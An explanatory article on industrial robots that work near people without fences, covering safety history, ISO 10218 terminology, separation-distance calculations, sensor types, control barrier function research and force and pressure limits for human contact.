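# AI-enabled industrial robots that work alongside people without fences

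## Why were industrial robots fenced in, and what replaces the fence?

An industrial robot is an automatically controlled mechanical arm or similar manipulator that has three or more powered joints, or axes, and that users can reprogram for different jobs. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218), the international safety standard for these machines, defines them similarly. Factories use industrial robots to weld, paint, assemble, stack boxes and load other machines. Warehouses and laboratories use them too. Most repeat a fixed program behind a fence, but a growing number work in the open, near people. The research firm Omdia estimates that makers shipped nearly 150,000 robots of this kind in 2025, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. In a 2024 European survey cited by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, 10% of respondents in industry said their workplace had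 such robots.

Some newer robots also use machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This lets them handle parts that vary in shape or position. Removing the fence is a separate decision from adding machine learning, and it requires much stronger proof, because someone may lose a hand if the equipment that detects people fails, whereas a robot that fails to pick up a part can usually try again.

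### A program that runs almost blind

The first industrial robot, the Unimate, followed a stored list of step-by-step commands, and most robots are still programmed in much the same way. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the American National Standards Institute's introduction to the standard of that name, the Unimate's makers showed it in Chicago in 1961, and General Motors put it to work in a die-casting plant.

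A technician switches the robot to manual mode and picks up a teach pendant, a hand-held control unit with keys for moving the arm. She steers the gripper to a point above a casting and stores that position, called a waypoint. Then she lowers the gripper, stores another waypoint and adds a command to close the gripper. She continues this way until the arm has set the casting down in a lathe. She often has to stand within reach of the arm to see what she is doing, so it moves slowly during teaching. *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987), from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, limits the speed to 250 millimetres per second. When the program is complete, she leaves, closes the gate and switches to automatic mode. The controller then drives the arm through the same waypoints at production speed, thousands of times a day.

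During replay the controller mainly measures the arm itself. Sensors report each joint's angle, the controller compares it with the stored angle, and the motors correct the difference. A few simple signals come from outside, such as a switch that closes when a casting arrives. Nothing in this loop distinguishes a person from empty air. If the casting lies three centimetres to the left, the gripper closes beside it. If a person's head is in the way between two waypoints, the controller detects only that a joint is lagging, and it normally responds by increasing motor torque until an overload limit trips. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the result as a metal arm, possibly heavier than an adult, that swings from its start to its end regardless of what is in between.

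People can keep clear of a robot by learning its pattern, though only up to a point. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual for the agency's inspectors, calls the motion predictable as long as the workpiece and the environment stay constant. But it also warns that programs are often complex, that some movements happen rarely, and that one program can call another with different speeds and positions. A robot that stands still may only be waiting for a signal. In one accident in the manual, a service worker wiped the reflector of a light sensor while the cell was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent its signal, the robot resumed its path, and the arm hit him.

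### How the fence became normal

In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed to the third level of an automated storage system that Litton had built. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, he was looking into a malfunction when a robotic cart that moved parts to and from the racks struck him from behind and crushed him. The court dates the accident to 26 January, but most other accounts give the 25th. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* lists him as the first human killed by a robot. His family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

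A jury awarded $10 million against Litton, which settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Litton's argument was that Ford had promised to keep employees out of the storage area unless the lock-out, which disables the machine, was on. Litton lost on a point of contract law. The argument is still informative about how the protection worked: it depended on people following a procedure. A fence with an interlocked gate removes that dependence, because opening the gate stops the machine whether or not anyone remembered to. (A storage system with carts is only loosely an industrial robot in today's sense, but the hazard was the same.)

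Official advice in the United States came some years later, prompted directly by a different death, at a die-casting plant in 1984. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), from NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational safety research, recommended physical barriers with interlocked gates, a second line of sensors behind them, and a rule that operators should never be within reach of a working robot. A national robot safety standard followed in 1986. By 1987 OSHA described a typical barrier as a fence that nobody could get through, over, under or around with the gate closed. It accepted a low railing or a chain only where the hazard was minimal and a proper fence was not feasible.

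Sensors that could detect people already existed, but they did not replace the fence, for reasons given in OSHA's 1987 guidelines. The agency accepted pressure-sensitive floor mats and light curtains (rows of light beams that trigger a stop when a body interrupts them). It did not recommend detectors based on ultrasound, radio, lasers or television cameras unless a specific analysis showed them to be acceptable, because laboratories were still testing how reliably they detected people.

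A fence protects only the people outside it. The same guidelines cite Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, adjustment, cleaning and repair, when someone had a reason to be inside the fence. A fence also takes up floor space and rules out any job in which a person and a robot take turns on the same piece every minute.

### The vocabulary of protection

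Engineers regularly use six terms when discussing these robots. One installation can illustrate all six. In it, a robot takes rough castings from a bin and loads them into a lathe, while an operator brings new bins and checks finished parts.

The **robot cell** is the whole installation of arm, gripper, castings, lathe and safeguards. It does not have to include a fence. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) uses the term for any robot application that protects people from its risks, whether by guards, laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions. She works for the manufacturer Universal Robots and has chaired the ISO group on industrial robot safety.

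The **integrator** is the company that builds the robot into a working cell. It may buy the arm from one maker, the gripper from another and the scanner from a third. The arm's maker cannot know whether an arm will carry a four-kilogram casting with a sharp rim past somebody's face, so ISO treats the robot alone as an incomplete machine. A plant that buys the pieces and assembles them itself becomes the integrator and takes on all the integrator's duties. Nelson Shea notes that many such plants do not realise this.

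A **risk assessment** is the integrator's systematic search for ways the cell could hurt someone. It covers every task, including clearing a jam and sweeping up metal chips, as well as reasonably foreseeable misuse. For each hazard, the integrator estimates how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way, then chooses a countermeasure. In the lathe cell, the integrator might find that the operator can reach through the lathe door just as the arm arrives, which could crush a wrist.

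A **safety function** is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Stopping the arm when the operator reaches towards the lathe door is a safety function, but counting finished parts isn't, because a failed counter only makes the records wrong. Which functions qualify depends on the cell. For example, keeping the gripper closed is a safety function if a falling casting could break someone's foot.

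**Functional safety** is the engineering discipline that makes such functions fail rarely, and fail safely when they do. A common method is duplication. The switch on the lathe cell's door has two separate circuits, and a safety controller compares their signals. If a contact in one circuit sticks, the signals differ and the arm stops, even though the other circuit still works.

The **performance level** is a grade for how reliable a safety function is, from a (lowest) to e (highest). It comes from ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls that ISO 10218 relies on. Each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that would stop the function from working when someone needed it. Level a permits up to one in 10,000 hours. Level d requires fewer than one in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. A company with a thousand lathe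 cells running day and night, each with one door stop at level d, should expect fewer than nine such failures a year in total. The grade applies to the whole chain from the sensor through the controller to the devices that stop the motors, so an excellent scanner wired to a poor relay does not get a good grade.

### Why no robot is collaborative by itself

Sellers have long called lightweight arms that stop on contact "collaborative robots", or cobots. The term is still used in the trade, and the International Federation of Robotics, whose definition EU-OSHA quotes, applies it to robots with built-in limits on power and force. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 does not use the term. It refers instead to a collaborative application, a use of a robot in which a person and the working robot are in the same safeguarded space for at least part of the sequence. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements*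 (2025), the British edition of the standard's second part, explains that only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative.

The danger from a force-limited arm depends partly on the tool it holds. Suppose the arm stops once it presses on something with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram bag. A flat pad of ten square centimetres spreads that force to 0.1 newtons per square millimetre of skin, but a blade edge touching one square millimetre concentrates all 100 newtons there, a thousand times the pressure. With the same arm, software and force limit, the pad may well pass a risk assessment, but the blade will not unless a guard covers it or the arm stops before anyone can reach it.

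Safety depends on more than the tool. BSI's text contrasts a hot metal bolt, a small but harmful load, with a box of paper tissues, a large but harmless one. OSHA's manual warns that robots with a payload of only three kilograms can look harmless and still be used in very dangerous applications. Conversely, a large, fast welding arm that nobody would call a cobot can be part of a collaborative application if the cell reliably stops it before a person comes within reach.

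### Four ways to do without the fence

EU-OSHA describes four methods. An integrator can combine them in one cell, and each restricts the work in a different way.

In a *monitored standstill*, the robot stops when a person enters its space and stays still until the person leaves. The motors stay powered so that work can resume at once, and a safety function continuously checks that the arm is not moving. This suits jobs such as fitting a workpiece into a gripper by hand, but the robot does no useful work while the person is there.

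In *hand guiding*, the operator and the robot move together, but the robot moves only as the operator steers it. She uses a handle or joystick with an emergency stop, the robot's speed and position are limited, and the arm halts when she lets go. This lets her place a door panel that is too heavy for her to lift.

*Speed and separation monitoring* protects people by distance, so the robot can continue its program while they walk around. Sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops so that it cannot reach anyone while still moving. The required distance depends on the speeds of the robot and the person, the reaction and braking times, and the measurement error. This method works for large, fast arms, but it does not allow close work with them because the arm stops before a person reaches it.

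With *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch someone, but the force and pressure of the contact stay below set limits. This lets a person and a robot work at the same spot. The arm needs rounded, often padded surfaces, and it usually has to hit something before it stops. EU-OSHA notes that such robots carry less, have a shorter reach and move more slowly than conventional ones.

It is still uncommon for a person and a robot to assemble something together. According to the International Federation of Robotics, as summarised by EU-OSHA, a large share of these robots work beside people on separate tasks or take turns with them. In such cells, keeping the robot still while people are close, or monitoring its distance from them, is often enough to protect them.

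### What a context-aware robot senses

A fifth idea, common in the sales literature, is that a robot can be "aware" of its context. The phrase is vague unless it specifies what the robot senses. Here, a context-aware robot is one that changes what it does based on what it senses about the parts, the surroundings and the people near it. This covers four distinct cases.

- **The part.** A camera above the bin finds a casting that lies at an angle, and the software shifts the gripper's path to match. A force sensor in the wrist can likewise show that a pin has missed its hole.

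- **The surroundings.** Sensors pick up a pallet that sticks out into the arm's path or a lathe door that has opened only halfway, and the robot waits or goes around.

- **A person's presence.** A laser scanner near the floor reports that something is 1.4 metres away. It does not have to identify a human being. The cell can treat anything of sufficient size as a person, and the cost of mistaking a trolley for a leg is an unnecessary stop.

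- **A person's likely next move.** Cameras follow the operator's shoulder and arm, software estimates where her hand will be half a second later, and the robot turns to the other side of the bin.

Unlike the others, the last of these is a forecast, and it can be wrong even when every sensor works perfectly, because people change their minds. The International Federation of Robotics uses the term "responsive collaboration" for robots that react to human movement in real time, and places it beyond ordinary collaboration. Suppliers make bolder claims. Jasmeet Singh of the technology company Infosys, for example, told Manufacturing Dive that such robots can now predict behaviours and collaborate with people in real time, but he gave no figures on how often the predictions are correct.

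None of this requires machine learning. EU-OSHA observes that some of these robots rely on complex but deterministic programming, while others increasingly use learned vision and decision-making. A simple scanner with three fixed zones lets a robot respond to people without any learning.

### Adapting the task and adapting the protection

Sensing can change how the robot does its job or how the cell protects people. The lathe cell can use it for either purpose without the other.

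In one version, the castings arrive jumbled, and a camera and a learned controller (software, trained on data, that turns sensor readings into robot motion) work out a new grasp for each one. An ordinary fence with an interlocked gate surrounds the cell, as NIOSH recommended in 1984. If the controller makes the robot move wrongly, nobody is inside the fence to be hit.

In another version, the castings arrive in a tray with a fixed slot for each, so the arm can replay taught waypoints as a robot of the 1980s would. Instead of a fence, a safety-rated laser scanner slows the arm when the operator approaches and stops it when she comes closer, but the arm's task stays the same.

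The scanner's stop must be proven far more reliable than the learned controller's grasp. Suppose the controller grasps successfully 99 times out of 100 and makes one attempt every ten seconds. It then fails between three and four times an hour, which a production manager may accept because most failures only require another attempt. If the scanner's stop has to meet performance level d, it must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. A system that detected people only as reliably as this controller grasps castings would be useless as protection.

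An integrator who wants both kinds of adaptation can keep them in separate equipment. The learned controller plans the arm's motions, and an independent safety controller can limit speed or stop the motors regardless of the plan. When the learned controller steers the arm around an approaching operator, it saves time by avoiding a stop. The safety controller can still stop the arm if the detour fails.

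The separation is not complete, however, because a change in the task can change the hazard. A controller that chooses its own grasp may carry the casting with its sharp rim outwards, and a contact force that was tolerable with the smooth side outwards would no longer be. For cells that rely on limited contact force, EU-OSHA also advises that all robot movements be logical and predictable to the operator, so that she is less likely to bump into the arm. A controller that plans a new path for each casting is harder to predict than a program that repeats the same one. The integrator then has to assess the whole range of motions and grasps that the controller could produce, or restrict that range with safety functions that do not depend on the controller.

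## How does a robot keep its distance from people?

A robot that uses speed and separation monitoring must start to brake when a person comes closer than the protective separation distance. In a lathe cell with a laser scanner instead of a fence, the integrator has to make this distance long enough that the arm stops before the operator reaches it, but short enough that the arm doesn't stop for everyone who walks past. Much of the cell's design depends on this distance.

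### The distance, term by term

In the worst case, the arm moves straight toward the operator while she walks straight toward it, and the gap between them keeps shrinking until the arm stops.

The arm starts braking only after the scanner finishes its sweep, the safety controller processes the signal, and the brakes engage. If this takes t seconds and the arm moves at v metres per second, the arm travels v·t metres before it starts to slow down. If it then decelerates at a constant rate a, it stops in v/a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a) metres.

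The operator walks on during both phases. At a walking speed h she covers h·(t + v/a) metres. The integrator then adds a margin C, because distance readings are never exact and because a hand can be some way inside the monitored field before the sensor registers it. The protective distance R must be at least the sum:

R ≥ v·t + h·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in this form, which condenses a sum of six terms from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) gives the full sum, which splits C into the intrusion distance, the error in the person's measured position and the error in the robot's position.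 The robot's error is typically about 0.1 millimetres, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, so it hardly matters. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now includes the specification. It also requires the integrator to give the user the stopping distances in writing, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, requires integrators to assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and that a reaching arm moves at 2.0, as the safety-equipment maker Pilz explains in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. An integrator who measures the stopping time has to use the longest of ten measurements. The margin for reach depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026)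 gives it as 8·(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30, the integrator has to assume that a hand gets 128 millimetres through the curtain before the robot's controller receives any signal.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, worked with a mid-sized arm, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. Those values give the following distances, in metres:

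| Arm speed | Arm before braking | Arm while braking | Person walking | Margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 1 m/s | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1.48 |
| 2 m/s | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.25 | 2.87 |

The distance a person walks before the robot stops is the largest part of the separation distance at every robot speed. The integrator can reduce it only by making the robot stop sooner. Better brakes do this, and they also shorten the distance the arm travels. When the arm moves at 2 m/s, doubling the deceleration cuts the total from 2.87 to 1.83 metres, whereas halving the reaction time saves only 27 centimetres.

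The protective distance is too short to protect someone who runs. An arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.55 seconds to stop. A worker running at 3 m/s covers 1.65 metres in that time, more than the protective distance of 1.48 metres.

### Floor space, cycle time and a field test

Suppose the arm can reach one metre in every direction from its base. A fixed protective zone has to start from the outermost point of that reach, so at 0.5 m/s it has a radius of 1.94 metres and covers 12 square metres. At 1 m/s it covers 19 square metres, and at 2 m/s it covers 47. People may enter the zone, unlike a fenced area, but the arm stops whenever someone does. To maintain output, a plant therefore has to keep most of that floor clear.

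A slower arm needs less floor space around it but takes longer to do each job. Ignoring acceleration, an arm that travels six metres for each casting takes three seconds at 2 m/s and twelve at 0.5 m/s. One compromise is to surround the protective zone with a warning zone. The arm slows steadily as a person crosses the warning zone and stops only if she enters the protective zone. ISO/TS 15066 also lets the integrator recalculate the required distance continuously from the actual speeds of the arm and the person, so that a slow arm needs little room.

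Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that the usual sensors cannot distinguish a worker from an automated vehicle delivering parts, so the robot arm stops unnecessarily for vehicles. They proposed using thermal cameras to distinguish the two, and in their tests the cameras detected an operator up to four metres away. However, clothing hides much of a person's heat, and a system that lets vehicles come closer than people must not mistake a heavily dressed worker for a vehicle.

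Bajrami and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation (IPA) in Stuttgart, tested a different way to avoid needless stops. Their paper starts from a trade-off in the formula. A large protective zone lets the arm move fast, but passers-by keep setting it off. People seldom enter a small zone, but the arm then has to move slowly or brake harder, and heavy arms cannot brake much harder without straining the drives or the load. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell first starts up.

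Researchers mounted a colour-and-depth camera in two working robot cells at two companies. Software located 18 points on each person's body, plotted the person's position on the floor plan, and classified them as working at the cell or just passing. It then combined the positions from several shifts into a heatmap. In both cells, the operators mostly stood in a compact area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone. The software replayed the recorded paths against every permissible zone size, counted the stops each size would have caused, and recommended the one with the lowest total expected time lost to stops and slow running.

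In the cell the paper describes in detail, the protective distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Output rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Every candidate had to satisfy the formula, so the heatmap could not lead to a distance below the safe minimum. If neither zone had any distance to spare, the braking values in the table above would limit the arm to 0.96 m/s with the smaller zone, compared with 1.21 m/s with the larger one. Any output gain at the lower speed would have to come from fewer interruptions. Bajrami and colleagues could not publish the full data because of confidentiality agreements, and they call their figures indicative. For comparison, they cite a laboratory study in which continuously resized zones cut task time by up to 26.5% relative to a similar method.

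A safety engineer reviewed each proposed zone and, if it was acceptable, updated the risk assessment and put the zone into service by the normal procedure. The existing laser scanner continued to protect the operators, and the camera never controlled the arm. A camera error could therefore lead to a poor recommendation, but it could not disable a stop. The two companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise.

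The other companies approached were worried about data protection and would not take part. Even the two participants were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that a 9% gain is too small an incentive, and suggest using the method before a cell goes into service. That advice is hard to reconcile with their own finding that traffic differs from cell to cell and is unknown at that stage. A plant would have to film the site before the robot arrived, and the footage would be useful only if people walked the same way afterwards.

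### What the sensors detect, and what they miss

The standard sensor is the safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a flat plane and times the reflections. Fraunhofer IPA's *Safety Study AI Innovation Center* found that more than 40% of survey participants reported using scanners, light curtains and similar measures, while fewer than 5% mentioned robot skin or ultrasonic sensors. Joe Falco, an engineer at the US standards institute NIST, told Tech Briefs that the scanners in his demonstration detected operators at ankle level. That height works for someone walking, but an operator who leans over a bench can bring her head much closer to the arm than her feet are.

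A 3D time-of-flight camera can detect a person leaning because it measures distance at every pixel. It lights the scene and times how long the light takes to return. In Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*, the German maker Sick argues that its camera permits shorter safety distances because it reliably detects upper bodies. *Survey of Speed and Separation Monitoring Perception for Human Robot Collaboration* (Adamides, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the technology's physical limits. The light weakens quickly with distance and towards the edges of the picture, and long exposures blur movement. The frame rate also matters, because at 33 images per second, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels three centimetres between images.

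Radar sends out radio waves and can measure a person's distance and speed. It works through fog, smoke and some plastics, but gives a coarser picture than laser light. Ultrasonic sensors use sound. The Norwegian company Sonair claims, in New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, that its ultrasonic sensor, the ADAR One, covers 180 degrees horizontally and vertically to a range of five metres.

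PARU, a system that Fraunhofer researchers in Magdeburg presented in 2025, projects a line of light onto the surfaces around the robot at the distance the formula requires. Two cameras record the scene, and the system compares their images with those expected when nothing is in the way. A hand that crosses the line distorts it, and the robot slows or stops. The line moves with the robot's arm and shows workers where the limit is. The developers claim that the system detects even fingers, and that no other standard-compliant system lets people work closer to the robot.

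A sensitive skin lets the robot itself detect people. Capacitive skins sense the change in an electric field as a body approaches. The skin on Bosch's APAS robot has a range of two to five centimetres, according to Himmelsbach and colleagues. With the braking values used above, five centimetres is just enough to stop an arm moving at 0.25 m/s before it touches a person who is standing still. It is too short to protect someone walking, who covers 24 centimetres before the brakes engage. A newer capacitive sensor, the Hexopus from the Italian company AuraSensae, fits behind the gripper and has a range of up to two metres, according to its maker in *Acoustic and capacitive 3D sensors make their presence felt at Automate*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design. If that figure is accurate, the same arm could run at about 1.4 m/s.

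| Sensor | What can hide a person | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | Objects in the scanned plane; being above or below it | Usually performance level d |
| 3D time-of-flight camera | Objects in the line of sight; smoke or mist; weak light at the image edges | Level c for Sick's camera |
| Radar | Metal objects; a coarse picture that merges a person with her surroundings | Level d for some models |
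| Ultrasonic sensor | Solid objects in between | Level d for ADAR One |
| Projected light zone | Little, since a blocked view also distorts the line and stops the robot | Fraunhofer gives no level |
| Capacitive skin | Being out of range | AuraSensae is still seeking level d |

Sick's level c is one grade too low for many cells. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d for safety functions, although a risk assessment could justify a different level.

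Even a scanner that meets level d and works perfectly cannot detect someone behind a stack of pallets. The integrator has to address this through the layout or by treating every area out of view as occupied. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues at NIST worked on this problem early. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (2012), they added a check for blocked views to a system that tracked people with several scanners. Adamides and colleagues found that sensors mounted around a cell generally leave fewer blind spots than sensors on the arm, but need recalibration whenever someone moves the robot. Sensors on the arm don't need this recalibration, but the arm can block their view.

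### Two fenceless products from 2026

Mantis Robotics, a Californian company, builds the sensing into the arm. Its MR-1 lifts five kilograms, reaches 900 millimetres and moves at up to 10 m/s, according to Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (2026). The Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Mantis says that all the arm's safety features meet performance level d, that it is the first fenceless high-speed arm with such a certificate, and that users no longer have to choose between safety and speed. Leonida (2026), in *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety*, reports that the MR-1's base joint turns at up to 370 degrees per second, compared with 125 for an ABB arm of similar size.

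Mantis's announcement does not give a braking rate for the MR-1. If it brakes ten times as hard as the arm in the table, with the same reaction time and margin, the formula still requires 4.6 metres of separation when the robot moves towards a person at 10 m/s. At a distance of one metre, it could approach the person at about 2 m/s. That is much faster than the arm in the table, which would have to slow to less than 0.6 m/s, but only a fifth of the MR-1's advertised top speed. Mantis has since introduced a two-armed successor, the MR-X, and told The Robot Report that its safety system reacts to people without interrupting operations. That can be true only while people stay far enough away or the arm can move around them. The MR-1's certificate covers only the robot, so the integrator still has to assess the whole cell.

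Sensory Robotics of Cincinnati sells the SR-1, a system that plants can add to their existing robots. Its 3D time-of-flight sensors create a protective zone around the arm. The company's press release, *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), reports certification under UL 1740, a North American robot safety standard, and validation to level d, Category 3, which means no single fault may disable the protection. The release gives a dangerous failure rate of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 660 years of continuous running. The company told Electronics For You that the approval process examined how the system responds to equipment failures.

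The certificate supports the claim that the SR-1 reliably triggers a stop, but the press release also says that the arm will stop "instantly", which no arm can do. At 2 m/s, the arm in the table travels another 1.1 metres before it stops. Robotics and Automation News (2026) repeated a further claim, that the SR-1 works with "no restrictions on payload, reach, or speed". The certificate may contain no such restrictions, but the formula still requires more distance for a robot that takes longer to stop. If a heavier load halves the deceleration, the protective distance at 2 m/s grows from 2.87 to 4.95 metres. A plant that removes the fence around a large, fast robot may therefore need more clear floor than the fence enclosed.

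### Building the limit into the controller

A conventional safety system monitors the arm from outside the controller that plans its motion, and slows or stops the arm if a person gets too close. Researchers have also tried building the distance rule into that controller, so that the arm changes course or slows early and seldom has to stop. Control barrier functions are a popular tool for this.

The controller measures safety as a single number, the margin left before the robot reaches the safety limit. The controller lets this margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so the margin never becomes negative. For example, if the margin may shrink by at most twice its own size per second, the arm can reduce it at up to 1 m/s when 50 centimetres are left, but at only 0.2 m/s when 10 centimetres are left.

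In symbols, let x be the state of the system (the positions and speeds of the robot and the person) and B(x) the margin. The safe states are those with B(x) ≥ 0. At each moment the controller may only choose a command u for which

dB/dt ≥ −γ·B(x)

The constant γ sets how boldly the arm may approach the limit. It was 2 per second in the example. If the inequality always holds, then B at time t is at least B(0)·e^(−γt), which stays positive whenever B(0) is. If the system moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u, the rate of change splits into two parts:

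dB/dt = ∇B·f(x) + ∇B·g(x)·u

The first part happens whatever the controller does, for example because a person is walking closer, while the second depends on the command u. Because u enters linearly, a computer can search hundreds of times a second for the command that best serves the task while obeying the rule.

Parma and colleagues used this method for speed and separation monitoring in June 2026. Their margin is B = d_min − C, where d_min is the smallest gap that would occur between the person and the robot before the arm came to rest, if it began an emergency stop now. The software extrapolates the person's movement from her measured speed and acceleration, and recalculates d_min 500 times a second.

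They compared three controllers. The baseline applies the ordinary distance formula, solved for speed. With d as the current distance, the arm may move towards the person at no more than

v_max = √(h² + a²t² − 2a(C − d)) − a·t − h

The baseline keeps the arm on its path and slows or stops it. Method I adds the barrier rule and lets the arm leave its path to avoid the person. Method II also uses the barrier rule, but it can slow the arm along the path and allows only limited detours, so that the arm does not swing into a machine or another worker.

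In a simulation of 15,000 seconds, about four hours, each controller repeated the same pick-and-place task next to the same recorded human movements. The baseline completed 41 laps and reached every waypoint. Method I completed 994 laps but reached only 62.91% of the waypoints, which in a factory would mean many missed parts. Method II completed 789 laps and reached 92.91%. The mean deviation from the path was 1.4 centimetres for Method II and 3.8 for Method I. On a real UR10e arm hung from the ceiling, it was 1.1 centimetres for Method II and 2.3 for Method I.

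Much of the nineteenfold gain over the baseline may come from the choice of baseline, which treats the person as always approaching at 1.6 m/s, even when she stands still or walks away. ISO/TS 15066 already allows the integrator to use her measured speed. Parma and colleagues did not test a baseline that does so, which would show how much the barrier function itself contributes. The baseline's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Parma and colleagues report that it ran at 15% of nominal speed on average, against 81% for Method II, which completed 789 laps. At that ratio, the baseline should have completed about 146 laps rather than the reported 41.

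Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety". The mathematics is sound, but it assumes conditions that a factory may not meet.

One assumption is that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm stops. Parma and colleagues concede that real movement is jerkier and rely on the 25-centimetre margin C to absorb the difference. An ordinary step can use up that margin. Suppose the arm approaches at 1 m/s, the operator stands still, and B has just reached zero. The arm needs 0.55 seconds to stop. If she steps towards it at that moment and reaches 0.9 m/s by the time it stops, she has covered 25 centimetres and touches it. A hand can move much faster. The ordinary formula reserves 88 centimetres for the same case, and this caution is what makes the baseline slow. Frequent recalculation helps only until the arm is braking as hard as it can.

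The guarantee also requires correct measurements. The robot tests used a stereo camera and software that locates 18 points on the body, with a radar to cross-check the operator's position. If a machine blocks the camera's view of the operator's arm, the calculation leaves that arm out. Acceleration is especially hard to measure because the software derives it from changes in position. At 30 images per second, an error of one centimetre in a single image can produce a false acceleration of 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice that of a falling object. Smoothing removes such errors but adds delay, which increases the distance the formula requires the robot to keep.

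A third condition is that the controller can always find a command that obeys the rule, and in the real tests it sometimes could not. Parma and colleagues report moments when B was negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because she had moved too quickly for the arm to reverse in time. They call this potentially hazardous and suggest a larger C, which would lose some of the speed gained. The controller also failed to finish its calculation in 0.0004% of its cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time it reused the previous command, which matters little for two thousandths of a second but could matter if several failures came in a row.

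Method II is therefore better supported as a productive motion controller than as a protective device. A plant could run it above an independent safety controller with certified sensors, as it could any other software that plans the arm's path. But if that safety controller used the ordinary formula with a fixed walking speed, it would stop the arm in many situations where Method II keeps it moving. To keep most of the gain, the plant would need certified measurements of how people are actually moving. Parma and colleagues note that sensors with certified real-time tracking have begun to reach the market. However, the camera software in their own experiment learned to recognise bodies from example images, and such software is much harder to prove reliable enough to protect people.

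## How much force may a robot use if it touches someone?

A person and a robot handling the same piece cannot keep their distance, so an integrator can use power and force limiting, which allows gentle contact. The published force limit for a hand is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, if the arm traps the hand against a surface, and 280 newtons if the arm only bumps into the hand. The integrator has to convert such limits into a speed for the arm and then measure whether the finished cell stays within them.

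### A bump and a clamp

When a robot arm hits a hand in free space, the hand gives way and the force lasts a fraction of a second. When the arm presses the hand against a bench, the hand cannot escape and the force continues until the arm retreats. Engineers call the first transient contact and the second quasi-static contact. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, so DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets the limits for free impact at twice those for clamping. This factor comes from older experiments, most of which suggested a higher one.

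The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face. DGUV wants the layout of the cell to rule out any contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse. If the integrator cannot fully achieve that, they must make such contacts as rare as possible and measure them. Contact with the eyes or larynx is never allowed. In practice, integrators usually need a safety function that keeps the arm below a certain height, and often a guard as well.

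Some contacts are hard to classify because many arms retreat as soon as they detect a collision, so they may trap a hand for only a tenth of a second. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines quasi-static contact in one place by whether the body part is trapped, and in another also by how long the force lasts. An integrator could therefore justify a limit of either 140 or 280 newtons for the same contact. DGUV's test method applies both limits, so a short peak may reach 280 newtons but the lasting force must stay below 140. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) puts the switch from the higher limit to the lower one at half a second.

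### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits are based on measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a small metal plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults, who reported when the pressure began to hurt. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, which means about three quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below that pressure. A robot that stays within the limit can therefore still hurt most people slightly.

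The force limits come from a different source, a review of 180 publications by the insurers' research institute. The institute set them below the onset of even minor injury, which DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes as swelling or a small bruise. A contact has to satisfy both the force and pressure limits, because a soft pad can spread a force so widely that the pressure on the skin is low while the tissue underneath is overloaded.

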